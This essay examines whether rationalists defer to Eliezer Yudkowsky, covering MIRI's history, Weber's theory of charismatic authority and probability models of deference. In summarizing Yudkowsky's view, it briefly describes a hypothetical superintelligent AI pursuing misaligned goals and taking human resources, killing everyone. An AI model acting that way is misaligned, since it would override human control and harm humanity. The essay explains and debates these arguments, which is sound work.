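# Deference to Eliezer Yudkowsky and charismatic authority in the rationalist community

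## Yudkowsky, MIRI and the rationalist community

Eliezer Yudkowsky (born 1979) is an American writer on artificial intelligence, decision theory and human reasoning. In 2000 he co-founded the research nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, California. Later that decade he wrote the essays that the rationalist community formed around. The community is a loose movement of people who try to reason better and who mostly found each other through blogs. Yudkowsky holds that advanced AI will almost certainly kill everyone unless the world stops its development. Many people near him believe something similar, and it is not obvious why. They may have checked his arguments and found them good. They may also have deferred to him, meaning that his holding the view moved them further towards it than their own check of the reasons supports. In June 2022 the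 researcher Ben Garfinkel posted a case for giving Yudkowsky's views on AI risk less weight, and a long debate followed.

### From the Singularity Institute to MIRI

The institute's original aim was close to the opposite of its present one. Yudkowsky, then about twenty, founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to MIRI's own history, its goal was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* records that a project to write a new programming language, Flare, began for the same purpose.

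By his own later account, Yudkowsky had assumed that a mind far smarter than ours would work out what was right and do it, so the priority was to build one quickly. Sometime between 2000 and 2003, he came to think instead that intelligence is a capacity for reaching goals, whatever those goals are. A machine could be brilliant at physics and strategy and still pursue something no human would recognize as worthwhile. If it were also much more capable than we are, it would use the matter and energy we live on for its own ends, and we would die even if it bore us no ill will. He thinks such an AI is lethal by default because even well-meaning people would cause this outcome if they built it before anyone knew how to give it the right goals.

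Researchers now call that problem alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend or, more ambitiously, goals that are good for people. The word came into use about a decade later, and Yudkowsky's early term was "friendly AI". The institute moved most of its research to the problem. Its staff now write that Yudkowsky "realized" the problem existed, which presents it as a discovery. Critics see the same episode as a case of great confidence in a plan he later thought disastrous, and they also point to some failed forecasts from those years.

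The institute took its present name in 2013, around the time it sold the Singularity Summit, an annual conference it had run since 2006. For about five years its researchers mostly did foundational mathematics, on questions like what it would mean for a machine to reason and decide reliably. In 2017 its leaders began to worry that smarter-than-human AI might come fairly soon, and they tried more engineering-heavy research alongside the mathematics. In 2018 they adopted a "nondisclosed-by-default" policy, keeping much of the research private in case it helped someone build dangerous systems, according to Timelines Wiki. The policy made deference more likely because outsiders couldn't check the unpublished reasoning.

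By 2020 MIRI's leaders doubted that their own research, or anyone's, would succeed in time. They spent 2021 and 2022 publishing their views of the situation and dialogues with other alignment researchers. Yudkowsky also published his bleak "Death with Dignity" post in April 2022. After ChatGPT brought the subject to a wide audience, MIRI shifted much of its effort from research to talking to the public and to governments.

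### Who ran the institute

From 2004 on, somebody other than Yudkowsky always held the top executive post.

| Years | Top executive | Title | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004–2009 | Tyler Emerson | Executive director | Singularity Summit begins; move to the San Francisco Bay Area; the investor Peter Thiel becomes a donor |
| 2009–2012 | Michael Vassar | President | Summits continue; LessWrong gets going |
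| 2011–2015 | Luke Muehlhauser | Executive director | New name; turn to mathematical research |
| 2015–2023 | Nate Soares | Executive director | Large donations in 2017; research kept private from 2018; pessimism from 2020 |
| 2023– | Malo Bourgon | Chief executive officer | Turn to public communication and AI governance |

(The dates for Vassar and Muehlhauser overlap because the two held different titles.)

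Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI and has been a research fellow, a board member and, since 2023, chair of the board. None of these roles involves running MIRI day to day. A 2024 version of MIRI's *Our Team* page lists him under "Leadership" only as co-founder. The same page credits Soares, a former Google engineer, as the main author of most of MIRI's mathematical research agenda, so the technical program was not Yudkowsky's alone.

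The 2023 leadership change is the most useful evidence here because MIRI explained it publicly. Bourgon, who had been chief operating officer, became chief executive, Soares became president, and Yudkowsky replaced Edwin Evans as chair. Of the three, only Bourgon did not sit on the board at the time. MIRI said it made Yudkowsky chair to reflect the "de facto reality that his views get a large weight" in its strategy. It thus acknowledged that his influence preceded the title and did not depend on it, although this doesn't settle whether he had earned that weight by being right, by arguing well, or by being the founder.

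But according to the announcement, the three leaders disagreed about which technical research looked promising, and the board gave each of them a separate budget to fund what he preferred. This fits badly with a picture of everyone at MIRI following one man. The leaders could disagree about research directions and still agree about doom, but the arrangement shows that they had opinions of their own and a way of acting on them.

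### How readers met him

Many people first came across Yudkowsky through writing that was only partly about AI. From 2006 he posted essays about probability, cognitive biases, morality, decision theory and the nature of minds, at first on the group blog Overcoming Bias. The main body of these essays is known as the Sequences, which MIRI later published as a book. They teach readers to hold beliefs in degrees and to revise them by definite amounts as evidence arrives. In February 2009 Yudkowsky launched LessWrong, a community blog and forum for this kind of discussion. It is still the community's main meeting place, though a separate organization, Lightcone Infrastructure, now owns it.

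MIRI describes the essays as part of Yudkowsky's "field-building efforts". He wanted more people who could think clearly about AI risk, so he set out to teach them to think clearly in general. Readers who came to his AI arguments this way had already learned from him what a good argument looks like. This may have made them unusually hard to fool, since he repeatedly tells them in the essays to check the reasoning and ignore the speaker's status, but it could also mean that they were judging his arguments by standards he had taught them.

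The other big route was fan fiction. *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, which Yudkowsky released free online in installments from 2010 to 2015, is a very long retelling in which Harry has grown up with science and experiments on magic. It reached people who would never have read an essay on probability theory, and it helped start a small genre of stories that teach reasoning through their plots. The Center for Applied Rationality, which spun off from MIRI in 2012, teaches the same material in person at workshops.

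The rationalist community overlaps heavily with effective altruism, a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers and then do it. But a person can give to malaria charities on effective altruist grounds and have no interest in LessWrong. The two groups share a concern about AI, because anyone who compares causes by how much good they do will care a lot about even a modest chance of human extinction. They are also linked through MIRI's funding. By July 2022, Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker close to effective altruism, had given MIRI more than $14.7 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had given almost $900,000 and Effective Altruism Funds more than $670,000, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

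This helps to explain why Garfinkel and many of those who answered him argued on the Effective Altruism Forum. Its readers were choosing careers and giving away money based partly on views about AI that few of them could fully evaluate, so how far to trust Yudkowsky was a practical question for them.

### His view of AI risk

Yudkowsky's argument starts with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do anything a human can. *The Problem* (Bensinger et al., 2025), a statement he co-wrote, sets out the steps. It argues that progress will not stop at the human level, citing the board game Go, where programs went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. So AGI would probably lead quickly to superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at everything, including science and war. People in the field call this transition takeoff, fast if it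 takes days to months and slow if it takes years or decades, and Yudkowsky has long argued that it could be fast. The statement holds that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, and that with anything like today's methods, those goals would very likely be the wrong ones. It concludes that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill us, and that we would have no chance to correct the mistake. Yudkowsky's remedy is to halt the development of such systems worldwide until someone has solved alignment. A New York Times reporter recalled in 2025 that when they first met, Yudkowsky put the chance of AI killing the reporter at 99.5 percent.

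People in this community call a figure like that a p(doom), a person's probability that advanced AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. It is easy to misread because Yudkowsky's firmest claim is conditional: if anyone builds superintelligence with current methods, everyone dies. Someone could fully accept that claim and still have a much lower p(doom) because they expect governments to step in or the technology to stall.

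Even so, his number is very high compared with those of other worried experts. Bensinger and colleagues quote Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in AI, who suggested 10 percent as a reasonable figure for the chance of extinction within 20 years, and who said in April 2024 that he thought the risk was above 50 percent. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever all signed the 2023 statement calling extinction from AI a global priority. So the worry is not unique to Yudkowsky and his followers, and a person can pick it up from several eminent people who owe him little, but near-certainty is much rarer. If his standing has moved people beyond what the arguments support, the effect would probably be clearest in the gap between Hinton's numbers and Yudkowsky's.

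### The public campaign

Until 2023 Yudkowsky was mostly famous among people who already cared about AI. That spring he gave a TED talk and wrote an op-ed for TIME magazine that called for shutting down large AI training runs everywhere. *MIRI's April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reports that the op-ed was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week and led to questions at a White House press briefing. It also says MIRI changed its strategy because its leaders had grown more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and somewhat more hopeful that governments could agree to halt the most advanced AI work for a very long time.

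Scott Alexander, probably the best-known rationalist writer after Yudkowsky, also describes a disagreement about tone in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*. MIRI's people think the public is tired of careful phrasing and would respond to someone who speaks bluntly. Many others who worry about AI prefer a moderate message that preserves access to industry, universities and government.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Soares, came out on September 16, 2025. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, Soares did about half the work of making Yudkowsky's "polarizing style and extraordinary verbosity" readable for a general audience. The book reached seventh and eighth place on the New York Times bestseller list, and The New Yorker and The Guardian named it among the best books of the year. MIRI (2026) told its newsletter readers that the book might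 not have made the list without the community's help. The remark was a thank-you, but it also suggests that early sales came partly from people who already agreed with the book, so the ranking is weak evidence of how many others it persuaded.

MIRI's newsletter of March 19, 2026 reported that its communications team had grown from 5 people to 13. It also reported that Yudkowsky, Soares and other researchers had briefed Senator Bernie Sanders on superintelligent AI, and that Sanders had released a video of the meeting. A two-minute cut of the video spread widely on Twitter. The meeting may have taken place some weeks before the newsletter, since Sanders was in the Bay Area on February 20 for a town hall at Stanford, covered in San José Spotlight's *Bernie Sanders warns about AI tsunami at Stanford town hall* (2026).

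Sanders went further on September 3, when he announced a bill to permanently ban superintelligence. He was the first prominent American politician to call for such a ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). The evidence that the briefing led to the bill is weak.

In its announcement *Sanders to Meet with AI Leaders in California*, Senator Bernie Sanders's office asked whether AI threatens the human species and credited Hinton with the warning.

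On September 23, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced legislation for a new federal agency that would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development, according to *Press Releases* from Sanders's office. MIRI published its own policy statement that autumn. Aaron Scher wrote it, and MIRI lists Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky as endorsing it on the institute's behalf.

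## What charismatic authority is and how far Yudkowsky has it

Yudkowsky already had influence before MIRI gave him the title of chair in 2023. The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) called influence that comes from the person and not the title charismatic authority, and described it in his posthumous *Economy and Society*. An awkward speaker can have plenty of charisma in Weber's sense, which differs from the everyday sense of something like charm.

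### Weber's three types

Weber argued that people obey without being forced when they think an authority is legitimate, and he sorted authority by the reason they would give for thinking so. Under legal authority, people obey rules enacted by a proper procedure, and they obey a tax inspector only because those rules put the inspector there. Under traditional authority, they obey because their parents and grandparents did, as peasants obeyed a hereditary lord. Under charismatic authority, they obey a particular person because they think that person is extraordinary.

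These are pure types, and Weber expected real cases to mix them. He also declined to judge whether a charismatic leader deserved his followers. His definition depended only on how they regarded him. Weber used Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, as an example while allowing that Smith might have been a swindler. So calling Yudkowsky a charismatic authority doesn't imply that he is wrong about AI.

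In Weber's account, followers recognize a charismatic leader freely, and once they do, they feel a duty to follow. The leader claims a mission and can overrule custom and law in its name. Weber's formula for this comes from the Gospels: "It is written, but I say unto you." The leader also has to keep supplying proof, in the form of miracles, victories or good times for the followers, and loses authority after too long without success.

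This makes charisma unstable, as does the leader's eventual death. Followers and staff usually want the arrangement to continue, partly because they make their living from it, so they set up salaries, offices and rules for choosing a successor. Weber called this routinization. He saw the Catholic priesthood as a completed example, because a priest's powers come with ordination and don't depend on his personal qualities.

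Weber's theory doesn't fit Yudkowsky perfectly, because it is about commands, and Yudkowsky commands almost nobody but instead influences what people believe. The concept can be extended to people who accept a conclusion because of who holds it, but a person could believe everything Yudkowsky writes about AI doom and still ignore all his advice.

### Expertise, office and fame

People can also listen to someone for reasons that have little to do with charisma. They trust Geoffrey Hinton on neural networks because of his expertise. Other scientists could check and build on his work, and a stranger could find reasons to trust him in his papers. Malo Bourgon can sign MIRI's contracts because of his office, and when he leaves, that power will pass to the next chief executive. Fame is a weaker source of influence than expertise or office, and plenty of people read and loved all of *Harry Potter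 and the Methods of Rationality* without adopting any of its author's views about AI.

Yudkowsky has both expert and charismatic authority, which makes them hard to tell apart. Garfinkel (2022) wrote *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* to reduce his influence, but still granted that he "has probably spent more time thinking about AI risk than anyone else". That is a reason to listen to him as an expert. But researchers have few agreed tests of who is good at alignment, so newcomers can't confirm Yudkowsky's expertise the way a physics student can confirm a physicist's, and they have to rely more on their impression of him as a person. A rough way to separate the two kinds of authority is to imagine the same essay under an unknown name and ask how much less it would influence its readers.

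### Do readers see him as extraordinary?

The best source on this is *AGI Ruin* (June 2022), an essay in which Yudkowsky listed 43 reasons to expect that advanced AI will kill everyone. Most are about AI, but the last few are about the people working on the problem, including himself. He wrote that he "figured this stuff out using the null string as input", a programmer's way of claiming that nobody had to argue him into it. He thought that funders could not tell good alignment work from bad unless he closely supervised them and evaluated everything, and that he could see at once that every proposed plan would fail. After twenty-one years, he was still the one writing the list, and he took this to mean that "humanity still has only one gamepiece that can do that".

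Yudkowsky's suggestion that nobody else could have written the list was a remarkable thing to publish about himself, even though he qualified it. His evidence was that nobody else had written it, and he allowed that someone might have had the knowledge without being able to write it up clearly, though he wasn't hopeful.

In Weber's theory, followers decide whether a leader has charisma, so a high opinion of oneself is not enough. The essay drew more than 700 comments, which put some followers' views on record. One reader went through several points in detail and concluded that Yudkowsky was "more on the mark here than the rest of us manage". This is close to what Weber meant by recognition, except that the reader gave reasons that anyone could dispute.

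Evan Hubinger, then a researcher at MIRI, did dispute them, replying with excerpts from earlier writing by other people that he thought already covered some of the same material. A commenter called Vaniver agreed that the list contained little unpublished material, and added that the "null string" remark didn't fit Yudkowsky's own account of his youth. Yudkowsky partly conceded, writing that the string had been *nearly* empty and naming Hans Moravec, Eric Drexler and Vernor Vinge among the writers who had shown him that the subject mattered. He also invited Hubinger to list difficulties he had missed, with "bonus points" for any Hubinger hadn't invented himself, since so much of the field was "myself wearing various trenchcoats". Hubinger listed five. Yudkowsky encouraged him to expand them into a post, but maintained that the ones on his own list were more central.

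Hubinger, an employee of the institute, publicly challenged its founder's claim to originality, and the founder asked for more. This is hard to reconcile with the idea of a leader surrounded by disciples. But it doesn't show that ordinary readers felt as free as Hubinger, who had the technical background to trust his own judgment.

### The plea for people who don't need him

The same passages of *AGI Ruin* also contain Yudkowsky's strongest statement against deference. He told readers that agreeing with the document would not make them core alignment researchers, and that they would need to be able to "spontaneously write it from scratch". He had little hope of good work from anyone who had waited around for a persuasive argument. He wrote that he had tried very hard to replace himself, and that a world with a real chance of survival would not leave the job of pointing out lethal problems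 to "one tired guy".

In the 2022 debate, Rob Bensinger, a MIRI colleague, took Yudkowsky's view to be that if people defer to Yudkowsky, he becomes a bottleneck and the field fails. On this reading, a perfectly loyal follower is almost no use to him, which counts heavily against the idea that he wants disciples.

Yudkowsky says that some of his analysis is certainly mistaken, and he wants people who will find the mistakes. But his test of whether someone is an independent thinker and his peer is whether they noticed, unprompted, the same dangers he did. It is unclear how someone who thought just as hard and put the risk at 5 percent could pass. A reader who wants to be independent by this standard has a reason to reach Yudkowsky's conclusions.

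He also wrote that the ability was opaque to him and that he did not know how to train others in it. Weber likewise thought that nobody can teach charisma and that a community can only awaken it in people or test them for it. Yudkowsky's picture of himself probably comes closest to Weber's type here, although he wrote it as a complaint.

### Mission and proof

The mission is easy to find. Scott Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten that when he was making grants for AI work, he asked MIRI why he should fund it over groups with Harvard graduates or with Hinton as a spokesman. MIRI answered "moral clarity".

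Yudkowsky's sense of mission also goes back a long way. Ian Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, a hostile history of the rationalists, draws on an autobiography that Yudkowsky had on his website around 2000. According to the Chinese version of the essay, 虎嗅网's *研究员辞职警告AI可能毁灭人类 背后理性主义亚文化浮出水面* (2026), Yudkowsky presented himself in the autobiography as one of very few people qualified to steer humanity's technological transition, and compared himself to Buffy the Vampire Slayer. Duncan thinks Yudkowsky kept his sense of being the one who sees the danger over the next 25 years, even as his technical opinions changed a great deal, and *AGI Ruin* supports that view fairly well.

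Having a mission proves little on its own, since the founder of any charity has one. Yudkowsky's mission also places an unusual demand on his audience. His Harry Potter fan fiction teaches "heroic responsibility", the idea that if something terrible happens, you are personally at fault because you could have stopped it, and following the rules is no excuse. Hermione objects that this leaves other people very little agency, and Duncan thinks the book never properly addresses her objection. Whatever its faults, the doctrine encourages readers to act on their own judgement, so teaching it would be risky for a leader who wanted obedience.

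Weber's charismatic leader proves himself by winning battles or bringing rain. It is hard to say what would count as proof for Yudkowsky, who predicts human extinction, because no one would survive to see the prediction confirmed. His followers can only look to signs such as fast progress in AI or the number of eminent scientists who have become worried. Rapid progress fits Yudkowsky's warnings, but it also fits the views of people who expect AI to go well.

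Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar complaint in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They found no standard argument or single text that unites people worried about AI, but they did find "a central figure", Yudkowsky. If only a person holds the group together, that looks like charisma. All three writers work at Mechanize, whose critics say its work will destroy the world, so they have an interest in the dispute. Their description leaves out worried scientists who don't follow Yudkowsky, such as Hinton. Yudkowsky's book with Soares also gives critics a text to answer.

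### From person to institution

Routinization has clearly happened, and it happened early. MIRI's board, salaried staff and succession of executives are ordinary features of legal authority. Yudkowsky's chairmanship is a small example of personal influence becoming a formal position.

The community has something like a priest. Raymond Arnold, who now helps to run LessWrong, has described his role as that of a "village priest". In 2011 he invited nineteen friends to a New York apartment to sing about winter and the future. This grew into Secular Solstice, an annual ceremony in several cities. Duncan reports that nearly five hundred people heard a choir of twenty-eight at the Berkeley ceremony in December 2025, and that at the darkest moment Arnold told them he didn't think humanity would make it. Weber contrasted the priest, who serves an established tradition, with the prophet, who claims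 a personal call. But Arnold, not Yudkowsky, designed the ceremony, so it is better evidence of what members wanted than of what Yudkowsky asked for.

### The prophet charge

Several outside critics have used religious language about Yudkowsky himself. Watkins's New Statesman article (2025) is titled *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, Duncan's chapter on him is titled "The prophet", and Moonlight (2026), in *If You Build It, Their Monopoly Dies*, discusses him under the heading "The High Priest and the Philosopher King". Kleske (2026), in *Rationalists*, makes the most systematic case, describing the Sequences as the movement's "foundational scripture", which new members are expected to read and which people cite the way theologians cite chapter and verse. Kleske also reports that Greg Epstein, a Harvard chaplain who studies secular communities, sees founding texts, conversion experiences,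 an apocalyptic story and charismatic leaders in the movement.

These parallels are real, but they mostly concern texts and ceremonies. They show that the rationalist community does many of the things a church does, not that members believe in AI doom because Yudkowsky told them to. Weber's prophet also asks people to believe him because he speaks from revelation, whereas Yudkowsky publishes his premises and people attack them at great length in the comments.

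Ozy Brennan, a rationalist, interviewed ten people for *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025). They were connected with small groups that had formed around the rationalist community, some of which had gone badly wrong. Several interviewees thought the Sequences supplied the raw material for a cult. But Brennan thinks Yudkowsky himself "shows little interest in running one", because he has stayed out of community-building since the first group house, surrounds himself with people who disagree with him, and discourages social isolation.

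Brennan puts more of the blame on what readers hope for. Brennan thinks the Sequences implicitly promise an art of thinking that will solve your problems and put you among the few people shaping humanity's future. People who believe the promise often arrive wanting a trustworthy authority to remake their minds and then give them a part in the plan. They find ordinary people and some advice they could have got from a statistics course, and a few go looking for someone more impressive. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who has written about working at MIRI, told Brennan that rationalists distrust mainstream experts but can't always do better alone: "They do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities."

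Brennan's interviews were about the offshoot groups, so they are better evidence about those groups than about how the average LessWrong reader treats Yudkowsky. Brennan also acknowledges being close to the people involved. Still, Brennan's account fits Weber's idea of charisma better than the prophet charge does. If charisma depends on the followers, a man can have it without wanting it, so showing that Yudkowsky doesn't want to lead a cult doesn't settle how much authority his readers give him.

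### His essays against leader-worship

In December 2007, before LessWrong existed, Yudkowsky published several essays about how groups turn into cults. In *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult* (2007) he argued that any group with an unusual goal will become cultish unless its members keep working against it, just as a cool house warms up when the air conditioner stops. He thought that neither being right nor calling the group rational prevents this. He considered it pointless to ask whether a group is a cult, and preferred to ask "How much cultishness and where?" His example was science, where journals may favour papers by famous authors and can counter this by hiding authors' names from reviewers.

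That gives a fairly concrete standard for judging LessWrong. Early on, the site added a tool along these lines, the anti-kibitzer, which hid authors' names and scores. But readers had to switch it on, and those who didn't saw Yudkowsky's name at the top of his posts.

Yudkowsky's *Guardians of Ayn Rand* (2007) is about the novelist who preached reason and individualism but ended up casting out people who contradicted her. Yudkowsky saw nothing unusual in how this happened. Her admirers praised her more and more, she enjoyed it too much to stop them, and she discovered that she could crush people she disapproved of. He wrote that it is harder to fear authority when you are the one who has it. He thought she should have told her followers, "Study science, not just me!"

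This is good advice in general, but it was hard to follow in alignment because for a long time there was very little science to study, and Yudkowsky had written much of it. If his trenchcoat remark is even partly right, a student who looked for other sources would often have found him again.

In *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs* (2007), Yudkowsky tried to explain why some groups become more fanatical after an embarrassment. He compared this to atoms in a trap, where the fastest escape and leave the rest colder on average. Doubters leave a group first, so those who remain are more extreme on average even if none of them has changed their mind. He concluded that groups should tolerate dissent and wait until well after expelling someone first seems justified before doing it.

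One of his examples was the flying-saucer group in *When Prophecy Fails*, a 1956 book which reported that believers became more fervent when the saucers failed to come. In 2025 Thomas Kelly argued from archival records that the book had misrepresented the group, which soon broke up. Yudkowsky's mechanism could still be right, but the group is no longer good evidence for it. Whether it is right matters because Weber expected a leader's failures to dissolve the following, whereas Yudkowsky's essay suggests they could shrink it and leave the remaining followers more committed. Telling which has happened on LessWrong would require a record of who left and what they believed, and nobody seems to have kept one.

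It is doubtful that the warnings protect anyone, and Yudkowsky doubted it himself. He wrote in *Guardians of Ayn Rand* that if you tell followers to justify their beliefs by reason, they will take whatever the leader says and find a justification that other followers accept. His readers saw the problem too. Under *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult*, one asked whether talking about bias made them more open to criticism or only "more skilled at rationalising". Under the Rand essay, another joked "No fixed ideas!" and then added that the Sequences, of course, are canon. Someone replied in earnest that you have to engage with a canon but don't have to believe it.

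The essays could also backfire. Warning readers against trusting writers can make a writer seem honest, so they trust him more. Readers who have studied how cults work may feel immune to them. Duncan describes a related trap, in which a community devoted to overcoming irrationality starts to treat membership as evidence that a person has overcome it. These effects are plausible, but nobody has measured them.

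However, members do use these essays against their own movement. *Bad Omens in Current Community Building*, a popular 2022 critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, links to *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, and a post from the same year, *EA may look like a cult (and it's not just optics)*, links to *Every Cause Wants To Be A Cult*. Yudkowsky gave his readers a vocabulary for criticizing people like him, and they have used it for years, which is probably the best evidence that the warnings do some good.

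### Two hard cases

Roko's basilisk is the incident outsiders cite most often. In 2010 a LessWrong user called Roko posted an argument that a future superintelligence might punish people who knew it was possible but didn't help create it. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the topic for several years. He later said he had also "very foolishly yelled at" Roko and called him an idiot.

Users stopped discussing Roko's basilisk on LessWrong because Yudkowsky, who ran the site, banned the topic. Anyone with his administrator's powers could have done the same, so the users' silence doesn't show whether they trusted his judgement. The Alignment Forum's entry on *Roko's basilisk* describes the ban as part of a general policy against information hazards, meaning true or plausible ideas that could harm people who learn them. It adds that the ban backfired because other websites began spreading the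 story.

In Weber's terms this was mostly legal authority, exercised badly, though the yelling was personal, and a founder who decides for himself what is too dangerous to discuss has more freedom than an ordinary official. But some users openly disagreed with him. In the LessWrong thread *Todays xkcd*, about a webcomic that had mentioned the basilisk, one wrote that Yudkowsky had no business complaining that people learned about the basilisk from a hostile wiki when he had censored the subject on his own site.

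The case of Zack M. Davis, a programmer and longtime LessWrong writer, is better evidence of charisma because it didn't involve Yudkowsky's formal position. In 2018 Yudkowsky tweeted about gender and the meanings of words. Davis thought the tweets contradicted the Sequences, which teach that some definitions fit the world better than others and that people can't simply choose whichever they like. Davis describes what followed in *A Hill of Validity in Defense of Meaning* (2023) and later posts. He and several friends repeatedly emailed Yudkowsky to ask him to clarify his views publicly. Yudkowsky published a clarification in September 2020, which satisfied Davis until another post in 2021 reopened the dispute.

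Davis had already written essays defending his own view. He wanted a statement from Yudkowsky as well because he expected other rationalists to listen to it. This is a good reason to think that Yudkowsky had authority beyond his arguments. Davis's account is one-sided, since it largely leaves out what Yudkowsky wrote to him in private, and one man's long campaign can't show how common the attitude was.

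Yet Davis was using Yudkowsky's own essays against him. Weber's charismatic leader can set aside what is written, but Davis argued that Yudkowsky was bound by what he himself had written. When the answers disappointed him, Davis stopped trusting Yudkowsky as he once had and published his reasons at length on the website Yudkowsky founded.

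## What it means to defer to someone and when it is rational

Davis wanted Yudkowsky to speak up because he expected other rationalists to listen, and listening would not necessarily have been a mistake. Most of what anyone knows about medicine, history or foreign countries comes from other people. A person who refused to believe anything without checking it would know very little. It is harder to decide how far to move towards someone's view, and on what grounds.

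### Believing a person and obeying one

Epistemic deference, the kind at issue here, means believing something on someone else's word, as when a patient accepts a surprising diagnosis from a doctor. Obeying an authority means doing what they decide, which doesn't require agreeing with them. A researcher might spend a year on a project because the institute's director chose it, while privately thinking it hopeless. Organizations need some obedience of this kind because they can't wait for everyone to agree.

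In practice people slide from acting on someone's view to believing it. The director often does know more than the researcher, and someone who has worked for months on an assumption can forget that it was only an assumption. Respected people also tend to be pleased when others independently reach the same conclusions as them, which gives junior people a reason to present a borrowed opinion as their own.

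Philosophers have a strict definition of full deference. If H is a claim and p is the probability an expert gives it, you defer fully to the expert on H when

P(H | the expert's probability for H is p) = p

for every value of p. If a weather forecaster you fully trust puts rain at 70%, you believe 70%, and if the forecaster drops to 30% an hour later, so do you. Your own look at the sky counts for nothing once you have heard the forecast.

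Hardly anyone would admit to treating Yudkowsky this way. Partial deference is more common, and the simplest model of it is a weighted average:

new belief = w × (expert's probability) + (1 − w) × (your own probability)

Here w is the deference weight, the share of influence you give the expert. If you think a claim is 40% likely and the expert thinks it is 80% likely, a weight of 0.5 moves your estimate to 60% and a weight of 0.25 moves it to 50%.

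Averaging is only a rule of thumb that can go badly wrong. Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, repeats an example from the software developer Hal Finney. Two people want to know whether two hidden coins both landed heads. Each learns that a different coin is heads, so each reports a probability of one half. The average is one half, but both people should now be certain that both coins are heads, because anyone who had seen tails would have reported zero. Two people with different evidence can therefore both have reason to move past the other's estimate, so you need some idea of the evidence behind an opinion before you know how to respond to it.

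### Inside views and all-things-considered views

Your inside view is what you would believe from your own model of a question, before adjusting for what others think. Your all-things-considered view is what you believe after adjusting. Gregory Lewis, who was then researching catastrophic biological risks, calls these "credence by my lights" and "credence all things considered". He thinks a community has problems when its members don't say which one they are reporting.

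In his example, Adam and Beatrice are equally good judges of whether a tree is an oak. Adam puts the probability at 0.8 and Beatrice puts it at 0.4. Beatrice sensibly averages the two and starts saying 0.6. Charlie, an equally good judge with an inside view of 0.4, averages it with the numbers he hears and gets (0.8 + 0.6 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.6. He has unknowingly counted Adam's view one and a half times, because Beatrice's 0.6 already includes it. If Beatrice had reported her inside view, he would have got (0.8 + 0.4 + 0.4) / 3, or about 0.53.

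The error is small with three people, but in a community of thousands, where many have read the same writer and adjusted towards his views, nobody could work out how many times they had counted his opinion. To avoid this, Lewis suggests that people state their inside views in public but act on their all-things-considered views.

The separation also lets a person pursue an unpopular idea without overrating it. Lewis quotes the economist Scott Sumner, who sees himself as a "worker ant" nudging his profession towards the truth when he argues for his own theory of the economy, but says that if he were dictator he should carry out the consensus policy. Similarly, a researcher could work on Yudkowsky's picture of AI for years because they think somebody should, while still believing it is probably wrong.

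### When an argument makes its author irrelevant

Yudkowsky sums up his view of how much a speaker's standing should count as "argument screens off authority." Suppose a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each make a strange claim about rocks. If you hear only the claims, you should believe the geologist. But if both give full technical arguments that you can follow and that are equally good, the geologist's fame should hardly matter any more.

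"Screening off" is a term from probability theory, and Yudkowsky explains it with a garden sprinkler that runs for a tenth of the night. If you know only that it is night, the chance of a slippery path is 9%. If you know the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90%, whether or not you also know it is night, because night makes the path slippery only through the sprinkler. He applies the same reasoning to expert opinion. True claims tend to have good arguments, and good arguments tend to persuade experts. An expert's belief is evidence that a good argument exists, so it stops being evidence once you have the argument.

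Suppose a reader gives a claim a 20% chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 4. An expert then endorses it, and she thinks he is four times as likely to endorse it if it is true as if it is false. Multiplying the odds by four gives 1 to 1, or 50%. She then reads and checks his whole argument, and finds that it is as strong as she had assumed and that he had no other evidence. She should stay at 50%. If she multiplied by four again, she would get odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, because she would be counting the same evidence twice, once as an endorsement and once as an argument.

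This mistake is easy to make with Yudkowsky, because his readers get both the argument and his belief in it from the same essay. Someone can find the essay convincing, then feel further reassured because someone so clever believes its conclusion.

But this result holds only if the reader has checked everything. Suppose the factor of four came from two independent pieces of evidence worth a factor of two each, and she can assess only one. Her own assessment takes her from 20% to 33%. The endorsement can justify going up to 50%, because it is evidence about the piece she couldn't assess. Most readers of arguments about AI are in this position. They can judge whether a machine with the wrong goals would be dangerous, but not how likely modern training methods are to produce one.

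Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can stop relying on authority completely, because a good authority is more likely to know of counterevidence, and judging a step in an argument may take intuitions built over thirty years. He grants that the physicist E. T. Jaynes deserves slightly more belief on probability than he does, even when they say the same thing. But he has also found a small error in one of Jaynes's books, and he holds that the algebra there outweighs Jaynes's authority.

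One reader of the essay objected that published arguments are often a small fraction of what persuaded their author. Another noted that an expert and an amateur can know all the same facts about a murder case and the expert will still judge it better. The first objection applies especially to the research MIRI kept private, which outsiders had to trust or discount. A reader can also follow an argument without having checked it, and may find every step plausible only because they don't know what a good critic would say.

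### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

A reader who can't evaluate an argument can still try to assess the person making it. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice could reasonably choose between two experts who disagree, and listed five kinds of evidence the novice could use. All five exist for AI risk to some degree, but their quality varies a lot.

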